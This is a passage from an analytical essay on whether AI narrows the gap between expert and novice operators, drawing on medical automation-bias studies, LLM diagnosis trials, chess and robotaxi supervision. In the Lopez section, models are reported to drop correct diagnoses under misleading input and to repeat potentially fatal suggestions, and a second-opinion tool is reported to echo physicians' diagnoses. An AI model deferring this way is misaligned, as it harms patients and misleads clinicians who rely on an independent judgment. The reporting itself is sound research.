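The pattern looks less regular in larger studies. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. AI helped nonexperts more in six of these studies, helped experts more in two, and helped both about equally in nine. One of the nine, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), covered 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. In that study, neither years of experience, subspecialty nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who benefited.

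Being a specialist in one field is also weak evidence of skill in another. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, specialists in emergency medicine gained 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases. They were experienced doctors, but reading faint signs on an X-ray is mainly a radiologist's skill.

Less experienced doctors therefore probably gain more on average, but a hospital can't assume that any particular junior will gain more than a consultant. Even when juniors gain more, they usually still perform worse than consultants. There is still a good case for giving juniors the tool, since finding more cancers is valuable even if a consultant would have found more than they did.

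Almost all of these experiments gave the AI the same input whoever was using it. In ultrasound, though, the operator produces the image, and an unskilled operator can give the AI a poor one, much as a patient can give a chatbot a poor description. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports a live test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning, while the accuracy of the operators' biopsy recommendations hardly changed, from 69.8% before they saw the AI's result to 69.2% afterward. Five patients are very few, but the test suggests that studies using ready-made images miss part of the operator's influence.

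### Who notices wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects against an AI's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

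| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made less than 3 points of difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but even they got most of these cases wrong.

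An average score would largely hide this difference. If the AI were right 70% of the time, as in the 40 later cases, the table implies that very experienced radiologists would score about 10 points higher overall than inexperienced ones. If it were right 95% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the overall gap would be less than 4 points. But in the cases where the AI was wrong, when the hospital is counting on the radiologist, the gap would still be 26 points.

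The experiment's exact figures do not carry over to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the radiologists were responding to what they believed was a new product. The experiment also had no round without advice. The drop therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

A later study used real errors from a commercial AI product. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine doctors 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in blood vessels. Half of the scans contained at least one false alarm from the AI. The three least experienced doctors had worked in neuroradiology for six months to a year. Without AI, they rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly free of aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings.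 With AI, they did so in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced doctors did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

The least experienced doctors also gained most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, slightly more than the most experienced group. But the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, while the most experienced group's share rose from 88% to 94%. Neither change was statistically significant in so small a study. Taken at face value, these results mean AI closed the gap in finding aneurysms but widened the gap in clearing healthy patients from 7 points to 28. The novices recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false alarms, up from 9, so some healthy patients would have faced unnecessary tests and worry.

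### Missed cancers are harder to catch than false alarms

An AI's false alarm draws the doctor's attention to a specific place, but the AI leaves no mark on a cancer it misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined 60 cases with and without a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less. When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers were better at clearing the healthy patient than they were without AI.

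That experiment did not compare readers by experience, but the Singapore study offers some evidence. Goh and colleagues counted the disagreements between the AI and each group of radiologists. Together with the groups' scores, these counts imply that FxMammo detected 199 of the 250 cancers, missed 51 and raised false alarms for 23 of the 250 women without cancer. They also imply how the radiologists responded when they used it:

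| Response to the AI | Junior residents | Senior residents | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it detected a cancer | 72% | 73% | 80% |
| Found a cancer it had missed | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| Dismissed its false alarm | 87% | 89% | 86% |

Consultants were better than juniors at accepting the AI's correct detections and at finding what it had missed. The three groups were about equally good at dismissing false alarms. This differs from the aneurysm study, perhaps because even the junior residents in Singapore had several years of training.

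The counts don't show whether the AI caused anyone to miss a cancer, because the ones it missed may simply have been hard to see. Consultants also missed about two-thirds of the cancers the AI missed, which limits how well they can guard against its errors. When consultants disagreed with the AI, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for juniors. Overrides raise accuracy only if they are right more than half the time. Both figures would probably be higher in ordinary screening, where few women have cancer and most disagreements would involve false alarms.

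### How much training gives protection

Doctors may gain the experience that helps them resist wrong advice within a few years. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half the residents were in their first three years of training, and the others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents did so in 90.7% of cases with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

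The most worrying errors involved cancers that the AI rated as less risky than they were. Early residents handled 92% of the cancer cases correctly when the AI's estimate was right, but 48% when it was wrong. The wrong estimates did not mislead the advanced residents, although none of them was yet a specialist.

This result is much better than that of the very experienced radiologists in 2023, and the task may explain the difference. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described the scans in words, so the residents didn't have to find anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew how to interpret the written findings could see that the number didn't fit. The study can't separate the effect of the breast rotation from that of the extra years of general training. If the effect comes from the rotation, hospitals could require it before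 a resident uses such a tool without close supervision.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found signs that experience makes doctors better at telling good AI advice from bad, not just more suspicious of it. Wrong advice was most likely to mislead medical students, and this tendency fell steadily with experience. Doctors with 11 or more years of experience were the only group in which it did not outweigh resistance to the wrong advice. They were also the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

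Other evidence is less favourable to experts. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than nonexperts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI supported it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of mammography, found that errors did not differ significantly with experience of mammograms or of AI tools.

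Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than nonexperts to follow wrong advice. But in seven of the 11 studies of how clinicians acted on AI advice in general, expertise had no clear effect. Both findings can be true because a doctor who rejects bad advice and accepts good advice may follow the AI as often as one who does the reverse. Distinguishing these doctors requires looking at right and wrong advice separately, and most studies that do so find that the least experienced are the easiest to mislead. Experience protects clinicians only partly, and the protection seems to depend on knowing the subject well, not on having used AI before.

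### Wrong answers with convincing citations

Language models can make a wrong answer more persuasive by attaching sources to it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. The study appeared in August 2026, but CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model.

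The 46 participants, all physicians working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

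Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought at least one of its citations supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they judged that no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they thought at least one did. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they accepted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% if they did not.

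Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's, and more plausible errors may have come with more plausible sources. The size of the drop is also uncertain because there were so few cases, but it is too large to dismiss as noise. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's was not enough to protect the physicians.

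The study's extended data show that accuracy improved at every level of experience, but they do not break down resistance to wrong advice by experience. Only three participants were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after their residency. Trainees can therefore account for few of the abandoned answers, and wrong advice can evidently lead specialists to give up a correct diagnosis in their own field too. To spot the problem, participants would have had to notice that a passage on the right disease did not establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues propose testing systems that show physicians whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. If such a warning works, it could help specialists as much as juniors.

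## Whether stronger models need a skilled operator less

CORA's wrong answers led some dermatologists to give up a correct diagnosis. A doctor's mistaken reasoning can also lead an AI system away from a correct answer it would have reached alone. If stronger models are harder to mislead, unskilled operators will do less damage with them, and part of the gap between expert and novice operators will close even without training.

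*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers used 21 variants of eight models. Variants of the same model differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each variant received every case in three ways: without a doctor's input, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading version of that list. The misleading version left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The researchers told the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the doctor. They counted a model as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on its own list.

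| Model variant | Change with expert input | Change with misleading input | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 21 | +20.4 points | −5.4 points | 25.8 points |
| Qwen3-80B, no extra reasoning | +44.2 points | −11.7 points | 55.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +9.2 points | +0.2 points | 9.0 points |

The last column shows a simulated version of the operator gap. The gap was about six times as large for Qwen3, one of the weaker models, as for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest.

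Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a model that was already right in 80% of cases could gain at most 20 points. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score just by copying the list. Lopez and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from copying and how much from better reasoning.

The results for misleading input are stronger evidence, because better models tended to lose fewer correct answers even though they had more to lose. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9 when it reasoned first. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6 to 4.9 points, with no clear link to how much it reasoned.

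The misleading next steps in this experiment were drafted by a medical student and checked by a clinician instead of coming from doctors using the models, so the input was short, tidy and wrong in a controlled way. The models were also given the full case every time. A real doctor who misses a diagnosis may leave out the findings that point to it, as Bean's participants did with their symptoms, and a model can't easily avoid an error caused by missing facts. Some of the cases may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look harder to mislead than they would be with a new patient. All the models tested predate the current generation, which may be even harder to mislead.

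### Harder to mislead, but also harder to correct

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to commit to one diagnosis. They then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86.4% of the correct arguments and 45.7% of the wrong ones. With more reasoning, these figures fell to about 26% and 6%. GPT-4o accepted 100% of the correct arguments and 97% of the wrong ones.

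Suppose that a model is initially right in 65 of 100 cases, and that one operator always argues for the correct diagnosis while another always argues for a wrong one. At the rates for GPT-5 without reasoning, the first operator ends with about 95 correct answers and the second with about 35. At the rates for GPT-5 with more reasoning, they end with about 74 and 61. The gap shrinks from 60 cases to 13, but almost half of the reduction comes from the first operator doing worse.

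In this experiment, a narrower gap between experts and novices did not mean a safer system. A doctor who knows the answer can still ignore the model and record the right diagnosis. The loss matters more when an agent acts on its own conclusion, or when a doctor is only fairly sure and takes the model's unchanged answer as evidence.

Lopez and colleagues also had clinicians grade the misleading next steps by how much harm they could do. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and 5% in more than half of the runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once, GPT-5 with high reasoning 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11%. These percentages imply only 27 potentially fatal steps in total, so the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is about four steps.

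Developers can get some of this protection without a stronger model. When the researchers added a line expressing doubt about the doctor's own reasoning to the doctor's input, GPT-5 again made the diagnoses that misleading input had caused it to miss. A standing instruction that described the user as an inexperienced clinician had the same effect. Neither change reduced the benefit of expert input, so a hospital could apply one to everybody without working out which doctors need it. Identifying those doctors may be hard, since the programmers in the silent defect experiment were usually confident when they were wrong. However, neither change reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal suggestions.

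Another safeguard was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This removed most of the potentially fatal suggestions, but also about a fifth of the helpful ones.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Lopez and colleagues scored the model's output, while several trials have scored doctors' decisions after using a model and compared them with the model's own answers.

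In the best-known trial, led by Ethan Goh and Robert Gallo in 2024, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources such as search engines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2025 trial by Goh's group tested decisions about patients' care. According to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took longer, and they did not outperform GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so both trials are best read as evidence about older models, not current ones.

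One explanation for the 2024 result was that the physicians did not know how to give the model good instructions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to solve that problem by building a routine into their version of GPT-4. It analysed the case, compared its analysis with the physician's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. In the winter of 2024–25, 70 US physicians used it on up to six written cases from the 2024 trial. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others had to write down their own answer before seeing it.

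Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. The scores cover reasoning and proposed next steps as well as diagnosis, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of diagnoses were correct.

Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for the improvement since 2024, because the underlying model alone did about as well in both trials. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so comparing the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the tool and how much from more practised users.

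Years of experience made no significant difference to the physicians' scores in the later trial, and the tool helped mainly by preventing very poor answers. This fits the idea that good AI narrows the gap between operators. However, the trial included only physicians, almost all in internal medicine, with no medical students or patients for comparison. The second opinion improved the physician's diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12.

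The tool was supposed to form its opinion independently, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Some of the agreement a physician sees in a second opinion may therefore come from the AI repeating the physician's own diagnoses. Physicians can avoid this by asking for the AI's answer before entering their own, but that exposes them to automation bias.

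In the newest studies, no one operates the AI. One of them, published in *Science* in October 2026, examines Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which coordinates AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. The study uses a test from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The AI or the physician starts with a short summary and asks for more information. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full record and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

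*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The lead is very large, and the test covered deciding what to ask next, which earlier tests left out. But the study compared the AI alone with physicians working without it, so it can't show whether a skilled physician using the system would raise or lower the 83%. Hospitals would also normally send cases as hard as the first set to specialists, whom the study did not test.

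Simulated cases leave out much of an operator's work. The gatekeeper answers accurately and in medical language, but a real patient may be confused, forget a symptom or refuse a test. Nobody has to examine a patient or notice that they look worse than the chart suggests. Every case also has a definite answer, while many people who see a doctor get better before anyone finds out what was wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

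Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, included real patients whom a Boston hospital's emergency department had already treated. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). This is better evidence than a simulation, but hospital staff had questioned and examined the patients and written down what they found, so the model relied on skilled people even though nobody steered it.

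In *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors predicted that AI alone would probably soon give better care than physicians, with or without AI, on five basic cognitive tasks, according to the medical reference service epocrates. They expect physical procedures to keep clinicians involved. The trials so far show only that physicians using AI on written cases have not reliably done better than the AI alone.

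### When a better model needs better instructions

A stronger model can also make the operator's instructions more important. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from a new model depends on people changing how they use it. In December 2023, the researchers asked 1,893 people to use an image generator to recreate a picture as closely as possible, in at least ten attempts. They randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts, without telling anyone which.

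People using DALL-E 3 copied images more closely than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, this produced only 51% of the improvement. Almost all of the rest came from how people changed their prompts when they had the better model. Those changed prompts did not improve results when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could use it.

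The result depended on the task. In 2025, the researchers asked 1,857 other people to design a logo from a short brief. The better model accounted for about 93% of the improvement. The change in prompts accounted for about 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A logo has no single correct version, so the model can fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, whereas a user who wants to copy a particular picture has to describe it.

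In the version with automatic rewriting, GPT-4 silently expanded each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. In the copying task, this removed 58% of the benefit of upgrading from DALL-E 2. GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target picture, and it often added or changed details in ways that didn't match the target. In the logo task, rewriting made no significant difference. Both image generators are old, and a current system that could see the target would probably do much better, but people who ask for help at work often have the target only in their heads.

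These results are good evidence that users affect the results, but weaker evidence that they need to be skilled. The participants were ordinary members of the public who adapted by trial and error in less than half an hour. The upgrade also improved the worst results most. In the copying task, their estimated gain was about twice that of the best results.

Jahani and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why a better model might narrow the gap and still leave skill valuable. They let θ stand for the model's capacity, *s* for the user's skill and *x* for the effort the user puts into the prompt, and define the quality of the result as

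*Q* = 1 − e^(−θ*sx*).

Quality rises with all three and approaches a perfect score of 1. If each unit of effort costs the user *k*, the user does best by stopping when a little more effort would cost more than it adds. The quality at that point is

*Q* = 1 − *k*/(θ*s*).

The result therefore falls short of perfect by *k*/(θ*s*). If the model's capacity doubles, everyone's shortfall halves. A novice who was 20 points short is then 10 points short, and an expert who was 10 points short is then 5 points short, so the gap between them falls from 10 points to 5. But the novice's shortfall is still twice the expert's, and in this formula that ratio stays the same however good the model gets.

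The researchers offer the formula only as an illustration. It assumes that a perfect result exists, that the user knows what it looks like, and that more effort always helps. The last assumption would not hold for KPMG's recruits, some of whom made an agent's work worse by working hard on it.

### Amateurs, grandmasters and chess engines

Chess meets the first two assumptions fairly well, and people have played it with steadily improving software for almost three decades. In 1998, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in a match where both could consult a computer during the games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov said the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Two short matches can't prove that, but the software apparently closed the gap between the two operators by supplying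 the skill in which they differed.

The most famous result came from a 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament, in which teams could use any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Their ratings were about 1700 and 1400, while grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more. Cramton and Stephen used three computers at once and beat a team led by a grandmaster in the final.

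In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov credited their success to their skill at getting their programs to examine the right positions deeply, which outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' faster machines. He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one, even when both had computers.

Cramton and Stephen knew much less about chess than their opponents but were very experienced with their tools. The pattern was the opposite at IG, where people who were good with AI tools wrote poor marketing articles, and in the silent defect experiment, where experience with agents didn't help. Tool experience probably helped in chess because the programs of 2005 already contained most of the knowledge needed to choose a good move. The operators had to decide which program to believe and where to use computing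 time, and they could learn this from practice. However, a single tournament is weak evidence, since luck plays a part in any final.

The advantage did not last. At a freestyle chess event in 2014, teams that included people still won more games than engines playing alone, 53 to 42 by a widely quoted count, though the totals depend on how many of each took part. By 2017, an engine playing alone could win such a tournament. A free program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player.

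Overriding a chess engine became less useful as engines made fewer mistakes. The engines of 2005 probably still made enough mistakes for a good team to correct more moves than it spoiled. Later engines made so few that the same number of overrides would mostly spoil good moves, even if the team was just as skilled. An amateur who accepts every engine move now does better than an expert who intervenes out of habit.

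Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. With very strong engines available to everybody, roughly nine games in ten or more have ended in draws in recent world championship finals, and one or two wins can decide the title. Some players still believe that skill matters, for instance in choosing openings that lead to positions engines misjudge or in deciding which lines to analyse for days, though any advantage it gives rarely changes the result.

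Skill may still matter despite the draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so once both players are good enough, the score can't show who understands the position better. Many positions also have several moves that keep the draw, so a player can override the engine unnecessarily and do no harm by choosing another of those moves. The finalists also qualified through years of competition, so their games don't show how a beginner with the same engine would do. A beginner would probably draw most of them, but it would take an experiment to confirm that.

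### What chess leaves out

In most work, an operator has to describe the situation and say what would count as a good result, and a mistake in either can spoil the work of even a perfect system. A chess engine's operator can still choose a bad move, but doesn't have to explain the situation or the goal, because the engine has the entire position and the rules define winning.

Chess is therefore a better guide to some parts of a job than to others. In the Claude Code sessions, operators mostly decided what to build and left the agent to decide how. Writing code that passes a given test is like choosing a chess move, but deciding whether the company should refund a fee after 30 days is not, and a stronger engine would not have provided the answer. Reading a mammogram is closer to chess than treating a patient, because the image contains most of the information and the right answer already exists.

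Chess players also found out quickly whether their overrides helped. They could play thousands of games, count the results and stop interfering. A hospital may wait years to learn whether a radiologist was right to overrule the software, and a manager may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Without quick feedback, operators could keep overriding a system long after it has surpassed them. They could also stop overriding it too early, because a system that is right in 99% of familiar cases may do much worse in unusual ones, where nobody has counted its errors.

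The need for someone to say what is wanted may also shrink, because a company can write down its refund policy once and a model can ask a question when an instruction is ambiguous. Sayres and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that asked such questions. But Lopez and colleagues' results suggest a limit, because a model that is hard to argue out of a diagnosis might also be hard to argue out of a wrong idea of what its user wants. This is a guess, since they tested only diagnoses.

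Some goals can come only from a person, but that person doesn't have to be an expert. Two patients with the same throat cancer may reasonably choose different treatments if one of them sings for a living. A model might give more accurate survival rates than any surgeon, but only the patient, a novice at medicine, could say how much losing their voice would matter. A skilled operator can help by making sure someone asks the patient about this and by noticing when the patient has misunderstood the choice.

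## Robotaxis and the professionals who watch over them

A robotaxi passenger only enters an address, and the company's software and staff are responsible for the rest. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla runs a much smaller service and has mostly kept an employee in the car. Both companies have trained staff do the operator's job, so robotaxis are a working example of a specialist team. Tesla also sells cars that steer themselves while their owners supervise, so it should be possible to compare professionals with ordinary drivers.

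### What each operator can do, and how fast

An owner driving with Level 2 automation must watch the road throughout while the car steers and brakes. The driver can take over immediately, provided they have noticed the problem. Tesla's version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), monitors the driver's attention. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports the company's application for approval in Europe, the system slows the car to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings for long enough. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising is monotonous enough to wear down attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

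Safety monitors do similar work for pay. Waymo calls its monitors specialists, and they sit behind the wheel while the company tests its cars in a new city or tests a new type of car. In July 2026, Waymo was testing a Hyundai model this way and preparing to run cars without specialists in four more cities. In Austin, Tesla has mostly put its monitors in the front passenger seat, where they can stop the car but can't easily steer it.

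Waymo's driverless cars are at Level 4, meaning they need no supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area. When a car is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a human remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents don't watch the cars continuously and that the software can reject their advice. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. The agent then has to look at the scene and decide, which takes much longer. Remote assistance can therefore help a car that has stopped, but it can't prevent a collision that is one second away.

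Teleoperators drive the car themselves from a distance. Tesla lets them do so at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on seven companies. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 feet at 10 mph and almost 29 feet at 65 mph. Waymo told Markey that it does not drive cars remotely. It described one exception, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026): some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done this only in training.

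### Waymo's driverless record

The best independent evidence on driverless cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes to the police, so the researchers read each incident account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Even counting doubtful cases, they judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered would have been reported.

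That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes involving injury was 81% lower. But almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Nobody died, but that is weak evidence of safety because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

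Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The results by city look very different from those of IIHS:

| Area | IIHS: all crashes worth reporting, 2021–24 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
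| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | – | 87% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The IIHS figure for Austin is based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, so its newer figure is much more informative.

San Francisco is harder to explain, partly because the columns count different kinds of crash. The two sources also give very different injury crash rates for human drivers, 1.27 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' figures and 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo used the county, gave more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, and added an estimate for unreported injuries. That estimate raises the human rate by only about half,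 so most of the difference probably comes from location.

Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is about half the lower of the two human figures, even though Waymo counts injuries that IIHS would have judged too minor to report. There is little doubt that Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers, though how much lower is uncertain.

These studies compare Waymo's cars with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. They don't show how the cars would compare with an alert professional driver, or with a professional supervising the same software.

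### Why Waymo stopped driving on freeways

Neither comparison tests freeway driving, because both exclude freeways from the human figures. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second such halt in California in 2026 and that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety".

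Crash rates leave out cases where a car drives into a work zone without hitting anything. A robotaxi company can therefore have a low crash rate on city streets and a serious weakness elsewhere. Waymo had already tried to fix its work-zone problem after similar incidents in May. The DMV's restriction also covers driverless testing, but EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will continue testing with trained specialists aboard.

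### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

Tesla's record looks much worse at first sight. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles between June 2025 and mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla reports that an average driver has a minor collision about every 229,000 miles. Gioino concluded that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people, even though most had a safety monitor aboard.

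That comparison mixes two ways of counting. The 14 federal reports include a car that backed into an object at 1 mph and another that was stopped when it collided with a bus. Tesla redacted the descriptions of its crashes until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that, based on the full accounts, inattentive human drivers caused most of the crashes by running into or sideswiping the Tesla.

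Tesla's crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have reported 18% of Waymo's crashes and 35% of crashes at Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. If the same shares applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 3 to 6 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. If all 14 of Tesla's crashes counted, its rate would be 17.5. The true rate is probably in between, because Tesla's service began just after the government dropped many trivial incidents from its reporting rules.

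Tesla's crash rate can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because the mileage is an estimate, the companies drive on different streets, and 14 crashes are too few for a precise rate. Still, the published data don't suggest that a monitored Tesla is much safer than an ordinary driver, while a driverless Waymo clearly has fewer crashes. Having a professional in the car evidently doesn't guarantee a better record than capable software achieves without one.

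The accounts also show some faults that are clear even without a rate. A Tesla drove into a metal chain across a car park entrance in Austin in September 2025, and another did the same in Dallas eight months later. By July 2026, Tesla had filed reports on 22 separate incidents.

### Do trained monitors do better than owners?

To measure the operator gap in driving, researchers would have to compare crashes and near misses between trained monitors and ordinary owners using the same software on the same roads. None of the IIHS, Waymo or Tesla studies described here makes this comparison.

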